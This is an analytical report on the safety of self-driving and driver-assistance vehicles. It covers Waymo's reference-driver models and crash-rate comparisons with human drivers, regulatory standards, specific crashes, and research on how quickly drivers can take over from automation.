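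In one of the six cases, the attentive NIEON model did worse than the driver in the original fatal crash because it started at the simulated Waymo car's speed instead of choosing its own. The original driver had been travelling just below the speed limit, while the Waymo car was travelling at the limit. NIEON did not slow down from that higher speed and hit the turning vehicle slightly harder than the driver had.

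Of the 36 crashes that a responding driver could have avoided, the Waymo car prevented 20 by driving cautiously beforehand and 12 by emergency manoeuvres. NIEON provides no comparison for the 20 prevented by cautious driving.

### ReD, a model that has to choose

In 2026 Waymo introduced a successor, ReD (Reference Driver). It is the active inference model that Schumann and colleagues tested on braking, head-on and junction conflicts. ReD chooses its own manoeuvre, whereas NIEON carries out manoeuvres fixed in advance. It also doesn't need anyone to mark when the surprise begins, so Waymo says it could run ReD on thousands of scenes.

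More realistic behaviour can also make ReD easier to beat. In the head-on conflict where the oncoming car came straight at the driver, ReD usually crashed, as people did, so an automated driver could crash just as often and still match it. NIEON might have escaped more often, because it would have been credited with whichever swerve proved right. A regulator who wants robotaxis to equal an attentive person could reasonably choose ReD for such a scene, but requiring them to find an escape path whenever there is one would take a stricter standard.

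Waymo's announcement of ReD includes no results comparing its cars with the model. The published evidence that the cars outperform a model of a careful human in emergencies still comes from comparisons with NIEON.

### Driver models in regulation

Some regulators have written a reference driver into law. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while a person remains available to take over. When another vehicle cuts in, the system should prevent any collision that a competent and careful driver could prevent. In the regulation's basic model, that driver takes 0.4 s to perceive the risk, another 0.75 s to start braking, and a further 0.6 s to reach full braking of about 7.6 m/s².

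At 30 mph, that driver needs about 31 m to stop. With the rear-end formula, NIEON needs about 21 m if the evidence of danger is sudden, and about 34 m if it takes 2 s to build up. The comparison is rough because the two models measure response time from different events, but it shows that a fixed response time can be too lenient in a sudden conflict and too strict in a slow one. Scanlon and colleagues also criticise fixed response times, although their criticism favours Waymo's approach. A later amendment to the regulation added a second model, which can slow gently before a conflict becomes critical.

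The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and since January 2023 it has allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h (81 mph). It applies only in countries that have adopted it, and the United States has not. It also does not cover robotaxis with nobody in the driver's seat.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a broader standard. It requires the government to publish safety principles designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", but it doesn't specify a response time or braking rate for such drivers. The phrase resembles the one British courts use for careless driving. The Act became law in May 2024, but the scheme for authorising vehicles depends on further regulations, and in 2025 the government planned to have it fully running in the second half of 2027.

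The British wording covers everything a driver does, including choosing how fast to drive near a school, while the basic UN model and NIEON cover only the response once something has gone wrong. A car could therefore outperform both models in an emergency that a careful and competent driver, in the British sense, would have avoided.

### A child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. It had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and turned left onto 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the girl got out of the last one, walked towards its front and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The Waymo car was travelling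 at 17 mph when it braked. It hit her near its right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She reported minor injuries.

Early reports, including The Washington Times (2026), said she ran from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB's account, which draws on video from the school and the car, is more useful for judging what a driver could have foreseen. Children are likely to get out of cars queued beside a school at drop-off time.

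Waymo says its car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit a pedestrian. It also says that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver in the same position would have hit her at about 14 mph. A pedestrian is much less likely to be seriously injured at 6 mph than at 14 mph.

The difference between the two impact speeds, 6 and 14 mph, also amounts to responding only about a quarter of a second sooner. At 8 m/s², close to NIEON's full braking, a car needs 3.2 m to slow from 17 to 6 mph and 1.2 m to slow from 17 to 14 mph. The model human therefore started braking about 2 m later, a distance a car covers in 0.26 s at 17 mph.

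If somebody marked the moment the girl became a surprise a quarter of a second too late, an equally quick human would look 8 mph worse. An error of that size is less than the 0.3 s disagreement at which Engström's annotators had to discuss when a driver's surprise began. Nothing suggests that this happened here, and one would expect a machine to respond faster. But a single figure of 14 mph is more precise than the method can justify.

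Both simulated drivers approached at 17 mph, so the comparison can't show whether that speed was appropriate. Suppose, for illustration, that the Waymo car responded in 0.3 s and the human would have responded in 0.56 s. The first sign of danger must have come when the car was about 5.4 m from the point of impact. The table holds that distance and the 8 m/s² braking constant and varies only the approach speed.

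| Approach speed | Response in 0.3 s | Response in 0.56 s |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | Hits at 6 mph | Hits at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops 0.6 m short | Hits at about 9 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops 2.0 m short | Stops 0.6 m short |

The human approaching at 12 mph stops before reaching the girl, despite responding more slowly than the machine, which approaches at 17 mph and hits her. The response times are assumptions and the margins are small, so we can't tell from the table what would have happened on 24th Street. The table may also understate the benefit of a lower speed. The girl came from the car's left and met its right front corner, so she had nearly crossed its path. A slower car would have arrived later and might have missed her without stopping.

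### What the investigators are asking

The Waymo car was well within the 25 mph speed limit at the point of impact, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet (12 m) earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably speeding moments before the crash.

The published facts don't show whether the car obeyed the lower limit. On the table's figures, the car had nearly 7 m of road between the end of the zone and the point where the girl became a danger. It could have left the zone at 15 mph and reached 17 mph in that distance by accelerating gently, at about 0.9 m/s². It had just turned from a stop sign, so it may well have been accelerating. The car's own speed record should show whether it kept to the limit.

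Even if it did, it would have been gaining speed beside a queue of parents' cars. NHTSA opened an investigation on 28 January with the notice *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), to examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. The notice mentions a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles in the area. NHTSA also planned to examine how the system is meant to behave around schools, whether it keeps to posted speed limits, and what it did after the impact.

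NHTSA's investigation is a preliminary evaluation, the stage at which the agency decides whether a possible defect needs deeper study. In early September 2026, the NTSB was still conducting a separate investigation to determine the probable cause and recommend ways to prevent similar crashes, and the published account was preliminary. Waymo's comparison with an attentive human doesn't answer either agency's question about caution, because it takes the approach speed as given.

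### A yardstick built by the company it measures

Waymo selected the scenarios, built the reference drivers, ran the simulations and published the results. All the researchers behind the NIEON comparison and the 13,000-scenario test worked for the company. Most of the researchers behind ReD did too, and Waymo paid Delft University of Technology for part of the work. The ReD paper discloses two US patent applications that may cover some of its techniques.

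These interests don't make the findings wrong, and several choices went against the company. Waymo gave NIEON the best of three manoeuvres, assumed slow processing in its own car and had outsiders reconstruct the Chandler crashes. But many settings have no single correct value, so a company can change the result without being dishonest by choosing one defensible response time over another. In Santa Monica, a difference of a quarter of a second changed the result by 8 mph.

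Waymo can cite peer review of ReD, which appeared in *Nature Communications*. The journal's reviewers could assess whether ReD behaves like human drivers in the three conflicts. Their approval doesn't settle whether matching those drivers makes a robotaxi safe enough, which is for the public and its regulators to decide. In 2022, Waymo described the Chandler study as peer-reviewed. SAE International later scheduled a version by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), with the same results, for publication in April 2026.

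Released code is a stronger reply because critics can run it themselves. Waymo has published ReD's research code under a licence that allows non-commercial study and benchmarking. Researchers can change the penalty for a collision, or how fast surprise builds up, and see how much the benchmark changes. They can't rerun Waymo's side of the comparison, though, because the release doesn't include the software that drives its cars. An independent laboratory with access to both the model and the driving software could choose its own scenarios and keep them secret until the test.

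The Santa Monica case most clearly illustrates the objection that the tests start too late. Waymo replies that ReD can also model how a competent driver anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict altogether. An earlier version of the model partly supports this claim, since it slowed down when an object hid part of the road. But the published tests of ReD covered conflicts that another vehicle started, and the model's preferred speed in them was its starting speed. If ReD had started at 17 mph on 24th Street with those settings, it would have had no preference for a lower speed.

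A fairer test would start the simulation several seconds earlier, as the car turned into the street, and let the reference driver set its own speed past the queue. Whether ReD then slowed to 12 mph would depend on how heavily its designers weighed a few lost seconds against the chance of a child stepping out. Waymo says it is working with regulators and SAE International on how to use such models. If they adopt one, somebody will have to set that weight, and the company whose cars are being tested has an interest in the choice.

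## What crash records show about people and robotaxis

Waymo chose the scenarios and driver models for its simulated tests. It has less control over crash records, although it still supplies the mileage and describes its own crashes. The records now cover enough driving to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers on most kinds of crash. But they count outcomes, and a car that rarely crashes isn't necessarily good in an emergency.

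### Deciding what counts as a crash

The most thorough independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. It compares driverless Waymo cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024.

The main difficulty in comparing crash records was that robotaxi companies and human drivers report different kinds of crashes. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated cars, and until June 2025 the rule covered almost any contact. One report described a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers don't tell the police about more than half of their crashes, including about a third of those that injure someone.

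The researchers began with 1,692 company reports, which described 977 separate incidents. They removed those that happened off public roads, weren't really crashes or involved a car under manual control, plus two with unusable descriptions, which left 736. They then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. An airbag deployment always counted, but a complaint of pain from somebody who then left the scene usually didn't. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed any disagreements.

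The study counted 80 crashes classed as reportable and 79 classed as possibly reportable. Waymo's cars were driverless in 64 of these 159 crashes, which is 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Both rates exclude freeways.

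The result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement about which crashes to count. They rejected 308 of the 372 crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars in the sample. Counting all 372 would give a rate of 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. The company reports mentioned police involvement in 16% of the crashes that the researchers rejected. If the same share of Waymo's 308 belonged in the count, its rate would be about 2.3, still 44% below the human rate. The difference would disappear if the researchers had wrongly rejected 139 of the 308.

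### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which as of September 2026 covered 271.3 million driverless miles driven through June. It counts crashes by severity, regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

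Waymo takes its crash data from the reports to NHTSA and its human benchmark from police records of passenger vehicle crashes on the same kinds of road, again excluding freeways. It weights the benchmark toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. To account for unreported human crashes, IIHS excluded minor robotaxi crashes, whereas Waymo raises the human injury crash rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

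The company calculates 95% confidence intervals with standard methods for counts of rare events. The published rates imply about 182 injury crashes, against a benchmark of 1,023, and three serious ones, against 58. If we treat the benchmark as exact, the intervals are roughly 79% to 85% fewer injury crashes and 85% to 99% fewer serious ones. They account for chance but not for errors in the benchmark. They also assume that crashes are independent, which would be false if a software update gave the whole fleet the same dangerous fault.

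### The San Francisco benchmark

IIHS and Waymo disagree most about San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS found that Waymo's reportable crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Waymo's own comparison shows its largest reduction in injury crashes, 90%, in San Francisco. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found a slightly higher rate for Waymo, but the difference means little because Waymo had only two crashes there, compared with 1.9 expected at the human rate.

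Much of this disagreement comes from the human benchmark. If we adjust the institute's human injury rates for the same 32% of unreported crashes, they come to about 2.0 per million miles in Phoenix and 2.5 in Los Angeles, almost exactly Waymo's benchmarks. In San Francisco the adjusted rate is 1.9, but Waymo's benchmark is 6.7.

The institute's San Francisco figures cover the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mostly in the city during those years. Dense streets have more crashes per mile, so the institute's benchmark is probably too low for the streets Waymo used. Waymo's benchmark may be more accurate, but using 1.9 instead would lower its total reduction in injury crashes across all its cities from 82% to about 71%, and the number of crashes avoided from 841 to around 440.

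In September 2026, Waymo announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury, counting one person per crash. The figure is an estimate, but "at least" presents it as a minimum. The evidence for a large reduction in injuries is much stronger than the evidence for how many people avoided injury.

### What crash types show about emergencies

Waymo's cars could have few crashes because they avoid conflicts, because they respond well once a conflict begins, or because they are never drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Comparing types of crash helps separate these explanations. The table shows the institute's results for some types. A ratio of 1 would mean Waymo and human drivers had the same crash rate.

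| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striking another vehicle from behind | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |
| Being struck from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |
| Side impact or angled | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26 to 0.59) |
| Head-on | 3 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.45 (0.14 to 1.38) |
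| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.15 (0.06 to 0.40) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |

The most revealing figures are for two-vehicle rear-end crashes, in which Waymo's cars struck another vehicle twice and were struck 13 times. When both drivers are human, each such crash has one who strikes and one who is struck, so human drivers as a group are in each position equally often. If the same were true of Waymo's cars, a split at least this favourable would happen only about once in 270 times. This comparison doesn't require mileage data and hardly depends on which crashes people report.

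Crash records can't show why Waymo's cars so rarely hit the vehicle in front, because long following gaps and fast responses would produce the same record. A car that keeps a long gap may never need to respond quickly, and one that responds in 0.3 s can follow more closely without crashing.

Whether a car is struck from behind depends mostly on the driver following it, though a car that often stops for no visible reason should be struck more often. Waymo's rate of these crashes was no higher than that of human drivers, which is some evidence that its cars don't stop this way unusually often. Individual cases can still be hard to judge. After a three-vehicle collision in Denver in August 2026, two drivers said that a Waymo had stopped suddenly for no apparent reason, while the company said it was yielding to a pedestrian. Police cited the driver at the back for following too closely, according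 to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*.

The researchers also judged whether the Waymo was the main cause of each crash. They decided that it wasn't in 54 of the 64, a rate of about 1.1 per million miles, and that it was or may have been in the other 10, a rate of 0.2. Most human crashes involve two vehicles, so an average driver is probably the main cause of about half the crashes they are in. That would split the human rate of 4.06 into roughly 2 for crashes the driver mainly caused and 2 for the rest. On this rough estimate, Waymo's cars caused about 90% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers did, but were in only about 45% fewer crashes that others caused. Most of Waymo's advantage would then come from not starting conflicts. However, the judgements rest on descriptions that Waymo wrote, and some may favour the company.

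Waymo's newer figures suggest that its cars also avoid many conflicts that other people start. The cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while the benchmark predicts 404. If they had never caused such a crash but had otherwise done no better than an average person, they would still have had about 200. Even if the benchmark were twice as high as it should be, they would have had about 100. The cars must therefore be doing something else that helps, such as approaching more slowly, noticing sooner or braking earlier. In Waymo's simulated versions of the Chandler crashes, cautious driving beforehand prevented more collisions than emergency manoeuvres did, and the same may be true on real streets.

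The advantage is least clear in head-on crashes, where an evasive manoeuvre matters a lot. Waymo's cars had nine such crashes that set off an airbag, compared with about 13 predicted, and the company doesn't mark the difference as statistically significant. The institute's interval for head-on crashes also includes a ratio of 1, which would mean no difference.

The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, a copy of a federal filing, describes an SUV that sped across three lanes towards a Waymo in Los Angeles in September 2026. The Waymo had begun to slow when the SUV hit it head-on. A filing from Atlanta the following month, also copied by The Machine Record, describes a speeding car that hit an SUV and careered into the lane of a Waymo, which had stopped by the time the car struck it. Neither report mentions a swerve or whether there was an escape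 path, so they can't show whether braking was the best choice.

### Sober and attentive drivers

The human benchmarks include drivers who were drunk, exhausted or texting. They are the right comparison for judging whether replacing ordinary drivers with robotaxis would reduce crashes, but they are less useful for comparing a robotaxi with a careful person in an emergency.

Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. In a hypothetical case where impaired and distracted driving made up 10% of the miles and half of the crashes, sober, attentive drivers would have about 2.3 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for all drivers. Waymo's rate of 1.28 would be 43% lower than theirs, instead of 68% lower than the rate for all drivers.

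Attention may explain part of the difference. Waymo's cars had two single-vehicle crashes that caused injury, compared with 72 expected from the benchmark. A driver who falls asleep can run off an empty road, where there is no conflict to respond to, and a machine can prevent that crash just by staying in its lane.

Newer vehicles explain little of Waymo's advantage over human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, many of which have driver assistance. These claims were for harm to others, so they mainly measure how often a driver is liable for a crash, not how well the driver avoids crashes when other people make mistakes.

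Empty cars also have no occupants to injure, and 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the institute's count were empty. Waymo replies that its injury figures include people in other vehicles and on the street, and that crashes with airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether anyone is aboard, fell by the same 82%. Those are good reasons to accept the overall result, although empty cars probably still account for some of the reduction in injuries.

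### Too few deaths to compare

In the institute's data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one for every 45 million miles. At that rate, drivers covering Waymo's 271.3 million miles would be involved in

271.3 / 45.35 ≈ 6.0 fatal crashes

By late August 2026, Waymo's cars had been involved in three such crashes, according to Westword, and police or reporters blamed other drivers in each. In San Francisco in January 2025, a human driver hit an empty Waymo from behind in stationary traffic. In Arizona in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn. In Dallas in August 2026, after the period that Waymo's figures cover, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw him into the side of a Waymo.

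That leaves two fatal crashes, compared with six expected at the human rate. If Waymo's true rate equaled the human rate, there would be about a 6% chance of seeing two or fewer. The 95% interval for a count of two runs from 0.2 to 7.2, which includes six, so the record is consistent with a very large reduction in deaths and with no reduction.

If Waymo reached 408 million miles with three fatal crashes, the human rate would predict nine. The 95% confidence interval for three crashes ends at 8.8, so the difference would be barely statistically significant. With a fourth crash, the interval would extend to 10.2 and the difference would no longer be significant. Waymo also says it has driven too few miles to compare fatalities. Its "serious injury or worse" category includes deaths, but the combined figure can't show that deaths have fallen as much as serious injuries.

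### Easy roads and missing reports

Matthew Raifman, who studies automated vehicles at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks they are probably safer than human drivers in most conditions, but only "within the context of where the AVs are allowed to operate today". The Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* also reports experts' concern that the data come from places with mild weather.

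Waymo replies that its benchmarks come from the same cities, so the human drivers had mild weather too. This answers the objection for those cities, but it doesn't show how the cars would compare with people in snow. Road speed is a stronger objection. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the institute's study happened where the limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones. Slower roads could make Waymo's crashes less severe, and weighting the benchmark by location corrects for this only partly. On the other hand, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of people's. If its cars drive more late at night, when crash rates are higher, the comparison may be biased against Waymo.

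Sceptics also told the Los Angeles Times that companies have an incentive to underreport or misclassify crashes. Waymo points out that NHTSA can investigate gaps in the company's reports. Waymo also publishes the mileage and crash lists behind its figures so that others can check them. In a June update (Waymo, 2026), Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan says the consistency across cities supports the conclusions. None of this is an independent audit of the mileage, which IIHS also took from Waymo.

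Changes in reporting can look like changes in safety. The Los Angeles Times calculates that Waymo's reported crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor incidents in June 2025, so some of that fall comes from the reporting change. Crash records also omit dangerous mistakes that hurt nobody, such as most cases of driving past a stopped school bus.

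### Tesla, Zoox and the missing miles

William Riggs of the University of San Francisco told the Los Angeles Times that the best automated systems crash less than people do, but that nobody can say this of the industry as a whole. A crash rate can't be calculated without mileage, and Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* reports that Waymo is the only major operator to publish its driverless mileage voluntarily.

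Zoox, which Amazon owns, had 10 reportable or possibly reportable crashes in the institute's study, including those with a person supervising. The Los Angeles Times counts 18 Zoox crashes of any severity in California in 2026, up to October. Cruise had 50 crashes in the institute's study before it shut down, 41 of them driverless. The researchers thought Cruise's car was or may have been the main cause in 22% of the driverless crashes, compared with 16% for Waymo. With so few crashes, that difference could easily be due to chance, and it doesn't measure how often either company's cars crashed.

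*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all operators because mileage data are missing. This can show that an unusually small share of a company's crashes happen at intersections, but not whether its total is high or low for the miles driven.

Tesla launched robotaxis in Austin in June 2025 and had reported 14 crashes there by January 2026, two of which caused minor injuries, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. Fortune (2026) used an estimated 800,000 miles of driving to calculate a rate of one crash every 57,000 miles. It concluded that the robotaxis crashed about four times as often as the average Tesla driver, by Tesla's own figures, and eight times as often as the average American.

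The total mileage through November 2025 is uncertain. Fortune puts it at about 700,000 miles and Electrek (2026) at about 500,000. The eightfold figure also compares the robotaxis' crash rate per vehicle with a national rate, one crash every 500,000 miles, that counts each crash once however many vehicles are involved. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so an average vehicle is in a police-reported crash about every 300,000 miles. Using that rate lowers the multiple to about five.

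The human figure also leaves out unreported crashes, while Tesla had to report some that a person might not have. If only 22% of Tesla's crashes would have been reportable for a human driver, the share that IIHS found across all companies, its rate would be about 3.9 per million miles, close to the human rate of 3.5 in Austin. The true share is probably higher, because Tesla launched after NHTSA raised its reporting threshold. Based on the available facts, Tesla's rate could be anywhere from roughly equal to the human rate to several times higher.

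These early cars also carried safety monitors, so their record doesn't show what the software would have done alone. Remote operators were driving in two of the crashes. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* says that one drove up a kerb into a metal fence and another hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph.

More recent reports support opposite conclusions. EVwire's *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (2026) describes two crashes between mid-June and mid-July in which human drivers hit stationary Teslas. In November, a critic writing as Motorhead argued in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026) that Tesla's robotaxi crashes were increasing faster than its mileage. One month is too short to show much, and the critic's claim is only as reliable as the mileage figures it uses.

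Tesla's purpose-built Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four happened during driverless service, at about 5 mph or less, and that the two with reported injuries happened during higher-speed tests with a driver aboard. The driverless count has to be judged against miles driven, because four low-speed crashes would be a poor record over 100,000 miles but a good one over 10 million.

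## Passing control between person and machine in an emergency

Many vehicles now divide the driving between people and machines, so in an emergency one may have to step in for the other. A person may supervise a system and take over when it fails, a system may brake for a person who hasn't reacted, or a remote worker may advise a car with nobody at the wheel. The person or system stepping in needs enough time to respond effectively.

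### How long a takeover takes

Takeover time is the time between a request to take over, or a critical event on the road, and the person's first braking, steering or press of a button that returns control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. The mean takeover times averaged 2.72 s and ranged from 0.69 s to 19.79 s.

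People took over in 2.25 s on average in urgent conditions, typically with 8 s or less before a collision, and in 3.95 s when no collision was expected. In a study by Eriksson and Stanton, individual drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 s when there was no urgency, according to Claims Journal (2017).

Holding a phone or tablet added an average of 1.33 s to the time drivers needed to take over. Drivers were also about a second faster at their second takeover than at their first, so experiments that repeat the emergency make drivers look better prepared than they would be on the road.

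In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles and found that a minority of drivers take much longer than the mean to take over, so a request timed for the average driver comes too late for them. The studies they compared recommend giving drivers 5 to 15 s. Drivers may ignore a very early request because they take it for a false alarm.

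Some cars give drivers very little warning before they have to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real vehicles in situations that their steering systems couldn't handle. In both, the takeover request came only about half a second before the car left the lane.

### Acting before understanding

A driver can take the wheel without knowing what is around the car. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed 34 people animated motorway scenes lasting 1 to 20 s, then asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan and say which were faster or slower than their own. Their placement of the cars stopped improving after 7 to 12 s of viewing, but their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 s.

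Few drivers need to know where all the surrounding traffic is to brake for a stopped car, so these times are longer than the simplest emergencies require. They matter more for a swerve, which is safe only if the next lane is clear. Hidden hazards also take time to find. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* compared warnings of 4, 6, 8 and 12 s in a simulator. According to Lu and colleagues, drivers needed at least 8 s to detect a possible hidden pedestrian as reliably as they did when driving themselves.

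A request to take over can itself draw a driver's eyes away from the road. Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022), in *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, put 30 Volvo employees in a car that seemed to drive itself on public roads around Gothenburg. A person in the back seat was actually driving it, using pedals and a steering wheel hidden from the participants, who had been told that this person was only there to supervise the system. When the car sounded a tone and displayed a message, participants had 6 seconds to take over by pressing two buttons.

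Just before the takeover request, drivers' gaze was on the road about 40% of the time. One second after the request, this had fallen to 8% because most drivers had looked down at the message. Their attention to the road did not return to normal until about 15 s after the request. Measuring takeover time by the button press would not have shown this delay.

### A request four seconds before impact

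Suppose an automated car is travelling at 30 m/s (67 mph) while the person in the driver's seat reads. The car detects a stationary car 120 m ahead and signals the person to take over, but doesn't slow down. The times for looking up, reaching the wheel and checking the mirrors come from a simulator experiment that Lu and colleagues describe, and the time for acting is the average that Zhang and colleagues give for urgent cases. The distances assume that the person doesn't brake either.

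| Time after the request | Distance left | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 120 m | The request sounds |
| 0.5 s | 105 m | The person looks up from the page |
| 1.5 s | 75 m | Hands reach the wheel |
| 1.9 s | 64 m | Last chance to stop by braking at 7 m/s² |
| 2.25 s | 52 m | The person first brakes or steers |
| 3 s | 30 m | The person checks the mirrors |
| 4 s | 0 m | Impact |
| 7 to 12 s | | The person would have understood the traffic layout |

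The person acts about five seconds before understanding the traffic around the car. Braking hard at 2.25 s reduces the impact speed to about 29 mph. Swerving could still avoid the collision, but the person would have to do it before checking whether the next lane was free. If holding a phone delayed the response by another 1.33 s, the car would hit at about 60 mph even with hard braking.

The result changes if the car brakes moderately, at 3 m/s², from the moment it requests help. The average person, who brakes hard at 2.25 s, then stops about 21 m short of the obstacle, and the phone user about 5 m short. A car that could brake at 7 m/s² after 0.3 s would stop by itself with 47 m to spare. A car that detects a danger reliably enough to request help 4 s before impact should therefore already be slowing down.

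### Attention on long, quiet drives

Driver-assistance systems may not issue a takeover request, because the driver is supposed to be watching already. People find it hard to keep watching when nothing happens. If a system needed the driver to intervene once every 1,000 miles, a driver averaging 60 mph would watch it for nearly 17 hours between interventions.

People are also poor at spotting things they rarely see. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) cites a laboratory study in which only 1% of road scenes contained a hazard. Participants viewed the scenes briefly and missed 57% of the sudden, obvious hazards.

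Uber relied on the operator of its car in Tempe to supervise the car and catch its software's errors. The NTSB found that she was looking at her phone for much of the trip and looked up only about a second before the car hit Elaine Herzberg. The software had detected Herzberg more than four seconds before the operator looked up. Even if the operator had braked hard within 0.63 s of looking up, the fastest typical response time, she would have reduced the impact speed by only about 6 mph.

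A better-documented case occurred in San Antonio in February 2024. A Ford using BlueCruise, the company's hands-free driver assistance, hit a stationary Honda at 75 mph and killed the Honda's driver. The Ford's driver had been following directions on the central screen to a charging station. He had a clear line of sight to the Honda for about 12 seconds, but neither he nor the car braked or steered away.

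A camera monitored the driver's gaze and warned him twice, 29 s and 8 s before impact. At the second warning, the Honda was about 267 m away, roughly twice the distance needed to stop with a 1.5 s response. But a 0.2 s glance at the road reset the system's five-second timer, so a driver could look away more than 90% of the time without triggering an alert. In the last 5 s, he looked at the road for no more than about a second, and the system still classed him as attentive.

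An attentive driver would also have had difficulty avoiding the Honda. At that closing speed, under realistic conditions, a driver can first notice a stationary car growing larger in view at about 120 m, which is slightly too late to stop with a 1.5 s response time. The driver could still have changed lanes, as another driver had done moments earlier to avoid the Honda.

The NTSB investigated a second BlueCruise crash, this one in Philadelphia. An impaired driver going 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone hit a stationary car and killed two people. She was probably using her phone. The monitoring system could not detect whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in the same line of sight.

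### Eyes on the road and still no response

Better cameras could detect more drivers looking away, but not whether a driver expects to have to act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) studied this expectation on a closed track. Drivers supervised a highly reliable system for 30 minutes, until the car in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag.

In a test-track experiment, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers still crashed into an object they were looking at. They apparently expected the car to avoid it, although the researchers had told some of them about the system's limits. The experiment shows that watching the road is not enough to make someone take over. The crash rate on a public road could be lower, because people on a test track may trust the organisers to keep them safe.

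### Investigations of Tesla's supervised system

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system, despite its name. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded an investigation covering about 3.2 million Teslas to an engineering analysis, the stage that follows evidence of a possibly serious defect. The agency is examining whether FSD detects when glare, fog or dust has impaired its cameras and warns the driver in time. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that regulators found crashes in which the warning came too late, and others in which FSD never detected the vehicle ahead or lost track of it. In such cases, a driver who waited for an alert could not have prevented the crash.

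On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that the driver told investigators he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) on. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active. If it was, both the driving system and the driver-monitoring system missed something important.

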